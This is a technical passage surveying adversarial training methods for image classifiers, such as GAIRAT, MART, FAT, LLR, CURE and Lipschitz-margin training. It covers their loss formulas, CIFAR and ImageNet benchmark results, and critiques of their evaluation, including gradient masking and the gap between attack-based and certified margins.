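| Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 46.73 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 | 46.79 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 53.76 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 50.64 |

GAIRAT appeared to gain 5.85 points of robust accuracy for about one point of clean accuracy.

### Why GAIRAT's gains disappeared

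Results in the same paper suggested that GAIRAT's advantage depended on the attack used to test it. Moving from 20-step PGD to PGD+ lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 2.2 points, but that of standard adversarial training by only 0.7. When the researchers added GAIRAT's weights to TRADES, the same change lowered accuracy by 6.55 points, compared with 2.10 for TRADES alone. They also tested a smaller network with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to around 40% for both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training, so most of GAIRAT's advantage was specific to PGD. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and left it for future work.

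Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, showed that a small change to the attack removed the gain. They multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the loss that PGD uses. For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 44%. Multiplying the logits does not move the decision boundary, so the 55% figure came from a poor attack.

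The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why scaling matters. For an input x with true class y, it is:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\big(\nabla_x f^{\,j}-\nabla_x f^{\,y}\big)$$

Each term points towards one wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its nearest rival 0.8, and the eight other classes 0. The rival has only 22% of the probability shared among the wrong classes, and the remaining 78% pulls the attack towards classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 99.7%, so PGD moves almost entirely towards the class that is easiest to reach.

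In the linear classifier described earlier, large logits caused gradient masking by shrinking the gradient to zero. With GAIRAT, the logits are too close together and the gradient points in a poor direction. Hitaj and colleagues attribute this weakness to the rescaled loss, which biases the network towards certain images. The logits probably stay close together because GAIRAT almost stops training on an image once PGD fails to change its classification.

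GAIRAT's designers do not seem to have replied directly to this objection. Their paper concedes in its conclusion that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but not equally well against all attacks, and argues that nobody should expect training against one attack to stop every other. This does not answer the objection, because the attack of Hitaj and colleagues is still PGD, with the same budget and only a constant changed.

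Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack for a version trained with 500,000 additional images, but this result provides little evidence about reweighting. That version trains on two adversarial copies of each image, one from PGD and one from C&W, and weights them by ω and 1 − ω, so every image has the same total weight. It is also only 0.11 points more accurate than the method it modifies.

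Without additional data, GAIRAT does worse than standard adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists GAIRAT's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 17.54% for a ResNet-18, compared with 25.02% for standard adversarial training in the paper's own runs.

### Weights from predicted probabilities

Step counts take only a few values and depend on the path that PGD happens to follow. MAIL, a 2021 method, replaces them with a continuous measure called the probabilistic margin. It is the logit margin computed with probabilities instead of logits. In the version that uses the adversarial example x′, the margin and weight are:

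$$m=p_y(x')-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x'),\qquad \omega\propto\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-\beta)}}$$

The weight falls smoothly as m rises from −1, for a confident wrong answer, to 1, for a confident right one. β sets where the weight has fallen halfway, and γ sets how sharply it falls. MAIL also has versions based on the unaltered image and on the difference between the two. Like the logit margin, all of them measure closeness at the output, not in input space. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, MAIL reaches 22.44% under AutoAttack, better than GAIRAT but below standard training.

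MART, from 2020, concentrates on images that the network misclassifies or barely gets right. Its loss is:

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\!\Big(1-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first term of MART's loss is the usual cross-entropy on the adversarial example. The second lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class. The third, like the TRADES penalty, penalises differences between the predictions for the unaltered and adversarial images. Its weight is one minus the probability the network gives the true class for the unaltered image, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1. MART weights only this third term, whereas GAIRAT weights the adversarial loss itself. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced MART's weights in the third term with GAIRAT's, the results hardly changed.

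MART's advantage also depends on the attack, though less strongly. Wang and colleagues compared it with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, MART led by 1.2 to 1.8 points under 10-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the two methods differed by no more than about 0.1 points on all three datasets, while MART's clean accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower. With a larger network, MART led under AutoAttack by 0.70 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 on Tiny-ImageNet, again with lower clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues had earlier found a lead of 1.33 points on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, so the benefit seems to depend on the training settings.

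### Shorter perturbations and limits on margins

FAT takes the view that a strong adversarial example can do harm if it lies far past the boundary. Instead of the perturbation with the highest loss, it looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that still cause a clear mistake:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_j L(\theta,x+\delta,j)\ge\rho$$

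For cross-entropy, the left side of the constraint is the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The chosen point therefore lies just past the boundary, where a wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by ρ. If the attack finds no misclassified point within ε, the constraint does not apply.

In practice, FAT stops PGD early. In the two-dimensional linear classifier from the first section, the input (2, 1) starts with a score of 2, and each step of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.7. With a budget of 1, ten steps of ordinary PGD end at (1, 2) with a score of −5. FAT stops after the third step, at (1.7, 1.3), where the score first becomes negative, at −0.1. The setting τ is the number of extra steps allowed after the first mistake, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 6 during training.

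FAT is similar to MMA training, which also trains near the boundary point. But FAT does not refine the point by bisection, and it keeps the common ε as an upper limit, so it does not train for margins larger than ε.

At the best epochs in the table above, FAT gained 2.24 points of clean accuracy over standard training and lost 0.72 points under 20-step PGD. Under PGD+ it lost 5.14 points, so the shorter perturbations did reduce robustness. At the last epoch, FAT was only 0.28 points behind standard training under PGD+, mainly because standard training had by then lost about five points to robust overfitting.

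Increasing-Margin Adversarial training also gives each image its own perturbation budget. It starts with a small budget and raises it while the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, so the perturbation grows with the margin.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2022, deals with margins that are too large. They argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary farther out along adversarial directions than the budget requires, and that this excess costs clean accuracy. HAT adds a third term to a loss like that of TRADES:

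$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x+2r),\tilde y\big)$$

Here r is the adversarial perturbation, and x + 2r is a helper example twice as far from x as x + r is. Its label ỹ is the class that an ordinarily trained network gives to x + r, which is usually wrong for x. The second term trains the network to keep its prediction at distance ε from x, and the third trains it to change its prediction by distance 2ε. Together they encourage a boundary between those distances. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, HAT has 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack, while standard training has 56.56% and 25.02%. The results come from different papers, but they suggest that HAT gains clean accuracy at the expense of robustness.

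The two approaches can be combined, as in GAIR-FAT, because one changes how much an example counts and the other changes where it lies. Advocates of the two approaches disagree about whether robustness comes from training on nearby images.

### Removing the perturbation from the nearest images

Wang and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was adversarial training at ε = 8/255, with no perturbation for images the network already misclassified. They split the correctly classified images into boundary samples, which an attack limited to ε/10 (0.8/255) could make the network misclassify, and all others. For one group at a time, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero and kept the other group at the full 8/255.

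Changing the perturbations of the boundary samples barely affected the network's final robustness, and making them suitably smaller improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images seriously damaged robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weights or perturbations of certain boundary samples matters little for robustness. They suggest that full-size perturbations of these images act mostly as noise, because the network cannot learn a pattern from them that carries over to new images.

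The two groups probably differ greatly in size, which complicates the comparison. The paper does not report the share of images within ε/10, but the results of Ding and colleagues allow a rough estimate. For their network with standard training at ε = 8/255, an attack of size 4/255 lowered accuracy by about 17 points, so about 17% of the images had estimated margins below 4/255. If these margins were spread evenly, about 3.5% of all images would lie within 0.8/255. The share in the Robust Alignment experiment may differ and is probably larger early in training.

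A group that small could have little influence on robustness wherever its images lay. Reducing the perturbations of an equal number of randomly chosen images would test this, but the paper describes no such control. The group also changes during training. Once an image can withstand a perturbation of 0.8/255, it leaves the group and receives the full budget again, so most images may still get full-size perturbations for much of training.

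Even so, the result is some evidence against GAIRAT, because removing the perturbations from the nearest images should have noticeably reduced robustness if those images were the most valuable for it. But GAIRAT's large weights extend well beyond ε/10, to every image that PGD flips in the first half of its steps. Wang and colleagues also varied only the size of the perturbations, so their conclusion about weights is an extrapolation.

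The experiment supports the claim about clean accuracy for methods that shorten perturbations, but it provides no evidence that shorter perturbations make a network more robust. It also shows that perturbations can be shortened too much. According to figures from Ding and colleagues, about 35% of test images have margins between 0.8/255 and 8/255. FAT shortens the perturbations of such images so that they end just past the boundary. In the experiment, these images belonged to the larger group and received either the full budget or at most a tenth of it. The experiment did not try budgets in between, so it leaves the images whose treatment is most disputed largely untested.

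### Robust Alignment's own training method

Wang and colleagues built a training method, RAAT, on their result. It uses a budget of ε/10 for any image whose predicted label an attack of that size can change, and the full ε for the rest. Images that the network already misclassifies generally get the smaller budget too.

RAAT also adds a consistency term for images that the network classifies correctly:

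1. Make two copies of the image with different random crops and flips.
2. Attack each copy, and blend the two adversarial copies in random proportions.
3. Blend the network's predictions for the two unattacked copies in the same proportions.
4. Penalise the difference between the prediction for the blended image and the blended predictions.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The researchers want the network's internal features to change gradually with the perturbation while the predicted label stays the same. They call this goal robust alignment, and argue that standard adversarial training works against it by training the network to give the same confident answer everywhere within ε.

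For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Standard adversarial training had 82.92% and 46.74%, which is 0.77 and 1.20 points lower. An earlier consistency method, which compares the predictions for two attacked copies and uses the full budget for every image, had 83.42% and 47.72%. RAAT's results were 0.27 and 0.22 points higher than that, about the size of the variation between runs, so most of its improvement over standard training may come from consistency training in general. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the smaller budget and the consistency term each helped somewhat.

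On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, RAAT beat standard training by 0.80 points under AutoAttack and by 0.05 points in clean accuracy. TRADES was slightly more robust than RAAT (51.88% against 51.76%), but its clean accuracy was about two points lower. Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a recent training method that averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

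### Small changes in the logits of misclassified images

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, questions whether the images that a network still misclassifies under attack need any more training. Wang and Liu measured how far an attack moves a ResNet-18's logits by calculating, for each CIFAR-10 test image, the mean squared difference between its logits before and after the perturbation. They then compared the images that the network still classified correctly after the perturbation with those it got wrong.

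After ordinary training, random noise within 8/255 changed the logits more for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, as expected. Training on randomly perturbed images narrowed the difference but did not reverse it. After adversarial training, with 20-step PGD as the attack, the logits changed less for the misclassified images.

Wang and Liu infer that the network has already learned these images too thoroughly during adversarial training. In their account, it suppresses its response to the perturbation so strongly that training has no useful gradient left to move the boundary away from the image. They conclude that the boundary is in the wrong place for these images and that reducing the response further would not help.

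The measurement has simpler explanations too. An image with a small logit margin needs only a small change to flip, so a small change is compatible with poor learning. Halving all the logits around an image would also cut the measured change to a quarter without moving the boundary. The misclassified group also includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. In Wang and Liu's results for standard adversarial training, clean accuracy is 82.92% and accuracy under 20-step PGD is 50.61%. If the attack never corrects a wrong answer, the images that the network gets wrong without an attack make up about a third of the misclassified group. Their logits may be closely spaced because the network is unsure of them.

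The proposed remedy, RPAT, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on the adversarial example x′. With z for the vector of logits, and x̃ for the point a fraction α of the way from x to x′, the penalty is:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha},\ \frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

At the default α = 0.5, the penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the two ends, so it encourages the logits to change at a steady rate along the perturbation. It is also zero when the logits do not change at all, so it does not directly correct the small changes that Wang and Liu object to.

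They added RPAT to four existing methods, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averages over three runs:

| Method | Clean (%) | Clean with RPAT (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack with RPAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92 | 83.20 | 46.74 | 48.00 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 80.02 | 47.62 | 47.47 |
| MART | 77.93 | 75.44 | 46.70 | 47.03 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 | 84.12 | 47.72 | 48.98 |

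RPAT improved standard adversarial training and consistency training on both measures. It slightly reduced the robustness of TRADES and lowered the clean accuracy of MART by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training by 1.66 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.14 points.

RPAT's gains are smaller when it is added to a stronger method. Wang and Liu report that adding it to ReBAT on a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.63% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.00%. *Robust Alignment* lists RPAT with the same architecture at 82.27% and 50.75%, only 0.18 and 0.03 points above ReBAT.

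## Flattening and thickening the boundary

RPAT penalises uneven changes in a network's logits along an adversarial perturbation. Earlier methods applied similar ideas to the loss. These methods alter the boundary's shape or how steeply the output changes near it. Their designers expect this to enlarge margins, partly because adversarial training also flattens boundaries.

### Why curvature shortens the margin

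A second-order expansion approximates the score near an input x from its value, its gradient g and its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$s(x+r)\approx s(x)+g\cdot r+\tfrac12\,r^{\top}Hr$$

Two example classifiers have scores of 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₁ − 2r₂² after a perturbation r = (r₁, r₂). At the unperturbed input, both have a score of 1 and a gradient of (−1, 0). The first has a straight boundary at r₁ = 1, so its margin is 1. The second has the boundary r₁ = 1 − 2r₂², a parabola that touches this line at (1, 0) and bends towards the input on both sides. One of the parabola's nearest points to the input is (0.25, 0.61), so the margin is 0.66. DeepFool's first step goes to (1, 0) in both cases because it uses only the score and gradient at the input, which don't depend on the bend.

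Second derivatives can also shorten the margin without bending the boundary. If the score is 1 − r₁ − 2r₁², it falls faster as the input moves towards the nearest part of the boundary, which is a straight line at r₁ = 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive bounds that cover both cases. They expand the loss instead of the score. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, and u the direction of that greatest curvature. If the second-order expansion is exact, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation r* that changes the label satisfies:

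$$\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2\nu c}-\|g\|}{\nu}\ \le\ \|r^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{(g\cdot u)^2+2\nu c}-|g\cdot u|}{\nu}$$

Both bounds fall as ν rises if c and g stay the same. In the example, where c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 4, the lower bound is 0.5. The margin equals this bound when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, as in the straight-line case. For CIFAR-10 networks, the average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.90 after additional training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

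In practice, training changes c and g along with the curvature, so a flatter loss does not prove that the margin has grown. The linear classifier in the first section has a flat boundary, yet the largest second derivative of its cross-entropy loss at (2, 1) is 2.6. Dividing the weights by 10 lowers this to 0.06 without changing the margins.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few epochs of training on DeepFool examples greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. To test whether this flattening caused the networks' robustness or only accompanied it, they trained networks directly for low curvature, without adversarial examples. They called the method curvature regularisation (CURE).

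The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H measures the total curvature, and it equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. A short step h along z gives Hz approximately, as the change in the gradient divided by h. Only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE saves time by using one direction per image, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to unit length. It minimises:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$$

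Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong PGD attack. CURE also needs only 20 epochs, starting from an ordinarily trained network. The saving is smaller than it appears, because each update must differentiate through the two gradients.

Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE reached 36.3% accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 41.4% with a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable but acknowledge that CURE does slightly worse. They suggest that adversarial training may have effects that a second-order analysis misses, or that they did not find the best settings for CURE.

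Croce and Hein later confirmed both the gain and the shortfall using AutoAttack. They measured robust accuracy of 33.70% for the smaller CURE network and 38.50% for the larger one, compared with 44.04% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues. All three networks lost about three percentage points relative to their published figures, so CURE's robustness did not come from unusually strong gradient masking. Flattening the loss makes a network more robust, but CURE only approaches the robustness of standard adversarial training, using less computation.

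### Penalising departures from linearity

CURE compares gradients at two points. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead look for the perturbation within the budget at which a linear prediction of the loss is most wrong:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

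The change in loss under any allowed perturbation is the linear prediction plus its error, so its size is at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both parts:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta^*\!\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$$

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest prediction error. The second term flattens the loss, and the third makes it less steep in the direction of δ*. Searching for δ* takes several gradient steps, as in adversarial training, but Qin and colleagues expected to need fewer.

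They compared LLR with their own versions of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the networks below are WideResNet-40-8s with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The strongest attack aimed at every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts:

| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.27 | 57.94 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 50.53 |
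| CURE | 84.45 | 49.41 | 45.51 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 52.81 |

LLR beat standard adversarial training by 3.02 points under the strongest attack but trailed it by 1.50 points under the weaker one. The activation function also mattered, as standard adversarial training reached only 46.89% with ReLUs.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the LLR network was the only one whose accuracy AutoAttack did not lower, at 52.84%. A network that Rice and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, stopping before robust overfitting set in, reached 53.42% in the same evaluation. This shows that standard adversarial training can match LLR's robustness on CIFAR-10, but not which method is better, because the two networks differ in architecture and settings. LLR also saved little computation on CIFAR-10, since its networks used 10 or 15 search steps.

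The case for LLR is stronger on ImageNet at 4/255. A ResNet-152 trained using LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for standard adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR training took 7 hours, while adversarial training took 36 hours on the same hardware. However, Qin and colleagues tested the first 1,000 images and omitted their strongest attack, which would have had to target all 1,000 classes. The ImageNet lead also has less support because Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests covered only the CIFAR-10 network.

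Linearity alone explains little of that lead. Without the term that penalises steepness, LLR's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 41.3%, only 1.6 points above standard training. At the larger budget of 16/255, the full method had no advantage over standard training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3%, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose measuring how gradually the output changes across the boundary. Take two inputs that a network assigns to classes i and j, and follow the straight line between them. The thickness is the length of the part on which the gap between the two class probabilities, pᵢ − pⱼ, lies between two set levels α and β, averaged over many pairs:

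$$\Theta=\mathbb E\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{\alpha<p_i(x(t))-p_j(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right]$$

Here x(t) moves along the line between x_r and x_s, and the indicator 1{·} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues use a training image for x_r and an ℓ2 adversarial example aimed at a random wrong class for x_s. They usually set α = 0 and β = 0.75, so they measure from the boundary to the point where the network becomes fairly confident of the original class.

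In the linear classifier from the first section, the probability gap reaches 0.75 at a score of 1.95. The weights have length 5, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39, slightly less than the ℓ2 margin of 0.4. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduces the thickness to 0.039 but leaves the margin at 0.4. Thickness therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as on the boundary's position.

The margin is a special case of boundary thickness. If α = 0, β = 1 and x_s is the nearest boundary point, the whole line counts, and its length is the margin. Lowering β excludes the part of the line where the network is very confident. So two networks can have boundaries at the same distance from an input but with different thicknesses, if one network becomes confident closer to its boundary.

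Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in more than a dozen settings, changing the learning rate, the weight decay, another weight penalty, the number of epochs, or the use of cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. They found that thicker boundaries went with higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. When they raised β from 0.9 towards 1, the ordering by thickness broke down abruptly near 1.

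This does not show that thickness determines robustness better than true margins do. Two networks with different robust accuracies must have different margins on the test images, because robust accuracy is the fraction of those images with margins above ε. The comparison used average distances on training images, measured under a different norm and towards a randomly chosen class. Any of these choices could hide the difference. Thickness is more likely to be useful as a sign of overfitting, since overfitted networks tend to be very confident on their training images.

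Two models can also have the same boundary thickness but differ in robustness. Suppose the probability gap falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a line of length 1. The boundary is at 0.5, and the stretch where the gap is between 0 and 0.75 has length 0.375. If the gap instead swings between 1 and −1 three times at a steady rate, the total length of such stretches is still 0.375, but the first boundary is only 0.17 away. Yang and colleagues measure thickness towards adversarial examples because an attack tends to find the nearest crossing.

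### Mixup and noisy mixup

A training method called mixup tends to produce thick boundaries. It blends two training images in random proportions and trains the network to output their labels in the same proportions. If the network fits every blend perfectly, its output changes at a steady rate between the two images.

For two classes, Yang and colleagues prove that no output has a larger minimum thickness than one that changes steadily along the line. They divide the range of the probability gap, from −1 to 1, into 2c windows of equal width. The parts of the line that fall in different windows cannot overlap, so the smallest part covers at most 1/(2c) of the line. A steady change gives every window exactly that share. The proof assumes a perfect fit, and the oscillating output above can be just as thick. In experiments, mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training with weight decay,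 which gave thicker ones than training without it.

Noisy mixup replaces one of the two images with random noise half of the time and assigns the noise to an extra class called "NONE". Yang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with PGD and with perturbations made for another network:

| Dataset and method | Clean (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | Transferred, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
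| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4 | 25.7 | 11.7 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 60.1 |

Noisy mixup also raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary defects such as blur. The extra class explains part of the improvement under attack. When the researchers added the class without blending noise with real images, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 4.4%.

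Even 11.7% is far below what standard adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack could lower it further. These tests used noisy mixup instead of adversarial training, so they do not show whether adding it to adversarial training would help. The other settings that thickened boundaries, such as stronger weight decay and cutout, did improve the results of adversarial training, but perhaps by reducing overfitting in general.

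### Flat only where the attack looks

A network can resist the attack used in training without moving its boundary. Suppose the score at distance r along the direction of a one-step attack is 1 − 1.5 sin(2πr/ε). The attack moves the full distance ε, where the score is back to 1, so the label does not change. But a quarter of the way along, the score is −0.5 and the label is wrong. Training on the attack's end point would not correct this error.

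A penalty on curvature can also fail to detect the problem. The gradients at r = 0 and r = ε are identical in this example, so CURE's penalty would be zero if its step ended at ε. LLR's measure would be large, because the steep change implied by the gradient at r = 0 does not occur.

Qin and colleagues found this kind of failure in trained networks. WideResNet-28-10s adversarially trained with one or two attack steps had about 84% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, and their linearity error γ was around 10. With four steps, robust accuracy was 45.9% and γ was around 0.1. Researchers call this loss of robustness during one-step training catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the limited range of directions a one-step attack explores.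 *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one-step training at 8/255 as extremely unstable and classes the failure as a form of gradient masking.

Penalising nonlinearity helps only if the search for it is thorough enough. With a single search step, a WideResNet-28-8 trained with the linearity term of LLR had 93.0% clean accuracy but only 1.6% robust accuracy. A second step raised robust accuracy to 44.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 90.5%. Four-step adversarial training on the slightly wider network gave similar robust accuracy, so LLR roughly halved the number of steps needed.

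Mixup can produce similar false gains. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) blends hidden-layer activations instead of images. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 36.3% to 77.5%, while ordinary mixup raised it to 71.5%. Manifold Mixup gave no significant improvement against multi-step attacks such as PGD.

### Later penalties

Later researchers used linearity penalties mainly to make one-step adversarial training reliable. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty based on the same prediction error as LLR. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids computing gradients for the penalty. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a third point x_c a random fraction α of the way from xₐ to x_b. Its penalty is:

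$$\big|\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2$$

This takes three forward passes. It prevents catastrophic overfitting even with large perturbation budgets and long training, although too large a coefficient can make the weights overflow. Like CURE, these methods aim to approach the robustness of multi-step training with less computation.

RPAT applies almost the same formula to the logits and adds it to multi-step training, so its AutoAttack results are a more direct test of whether linearity adds robustness. On CIFAR-10, RPAT improved standard adversarial training but not TRADES, which already penalises changes in the output.

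*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) concludes that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, find instead that robustness peaks when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. They argue that lower values limit what the network can represent and higher values lead to solutions that generalise less well. The standard softplus has a largest second derivative of only 0.25, yet it improved adversarial training in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies explicit penalties on input curvature for a different goal, stabilising explanations of a network's predictions. These penalties require much more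 computation than the paper's own implicit method.

Penalties on sampled points or directions can miss curvature elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead derives an upper limit on the whole network's curvature from the curvature of its layers, and penalises that limit during training. This limit turns the second-order estimate into a guarantee. For example, if the score at an input is 1, its slope there is 1, and its curvature provably never exceeds 4, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the label.

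## Training for margins that can be proved

A limit on a network's slope also guarantees a minimum margin and is easier to compute than a limit on curvature. This minimum is called the certified radius. No perturbation shorter than this radius can change the predicted label, whatever attack produces it. The certified radius is a lower bound on the margin, whereas attacks give upper bounds. Training can increase the certified radius directly.

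### From slope to certified radius

A network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L if moving the input by any distance moves the vector of logits by at most L times that distance. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a certified radius from this limit:

1. A perturbation δ changes the true class's logit by a and a rival's logit by b, where a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖².
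2. The gap between the two logits shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. This sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, and it then equals √2·L‖δ‖.
3. The rival cannot overtake the true class while √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the gap.

The same argument holds for every rival, so the certified radius is:

$$r(x)=\frac{f_\theta^{\,y}(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_\theta^{\,j}(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

A logit margin of 0.5 with L = 1 gives a radius of about 0.35. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the logit margin to 5 but also raises L to 10, so the radius does not change. A larger logit margin increases the radius only if L grows by a smaller factor.

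The √2 can make the bound smaller than the true margin. In the linear classifier from the first section, the input (2, 1) has a score of 2 and a true ℓ2 margin of 0.4. If the two logits are plus and minus half the score, L is 3.54 and the formula gives exactly 0.4. If the logits are the score and zero, L is 5 and the radius drops to 0.28, although the boundary is the same.

The larger difficulty is finding L. Computing it exactly is impractical for a deep network, so most methods multiply the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product is a valid upper bound, but it is exact only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, with ReLUs in between. The product is 4 but the true constant is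 1, so the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the loss. The user chooses a target radius c, and training adds √2·cL to every wrong class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. To keep the loss low, the network therefore has to raise the correct class's logit above each of the others by the amount needed to certify c.

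This removes much of the incentive to scale up the logits. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 1, L is 1 and c is 1. The adjusted margin is 1 − 1.41 = −0.41. Doubling the logits doubles both the logit margin and L, so the adjusted margin falls to −0.83 and the loss increases. Scaling up helps only images whose certified radius already exceeds c. For the others, training has to increase the logit margin relative to L. A very large c favours a useless constant function, as a large TRADES coefficient does.

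The method needs no attack during training. Estimating L costs about as much as adding one image to the batch.

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. DeepFool found adversarial examples for the ordinary network at a median distance of 0.97, so that network's true median margin was at most 0.97. The certified radius is a lower bound on the margin, so the median margin must have grown. Comparisons based only on attacks cannot establish this, because attacks give only upper bounds.

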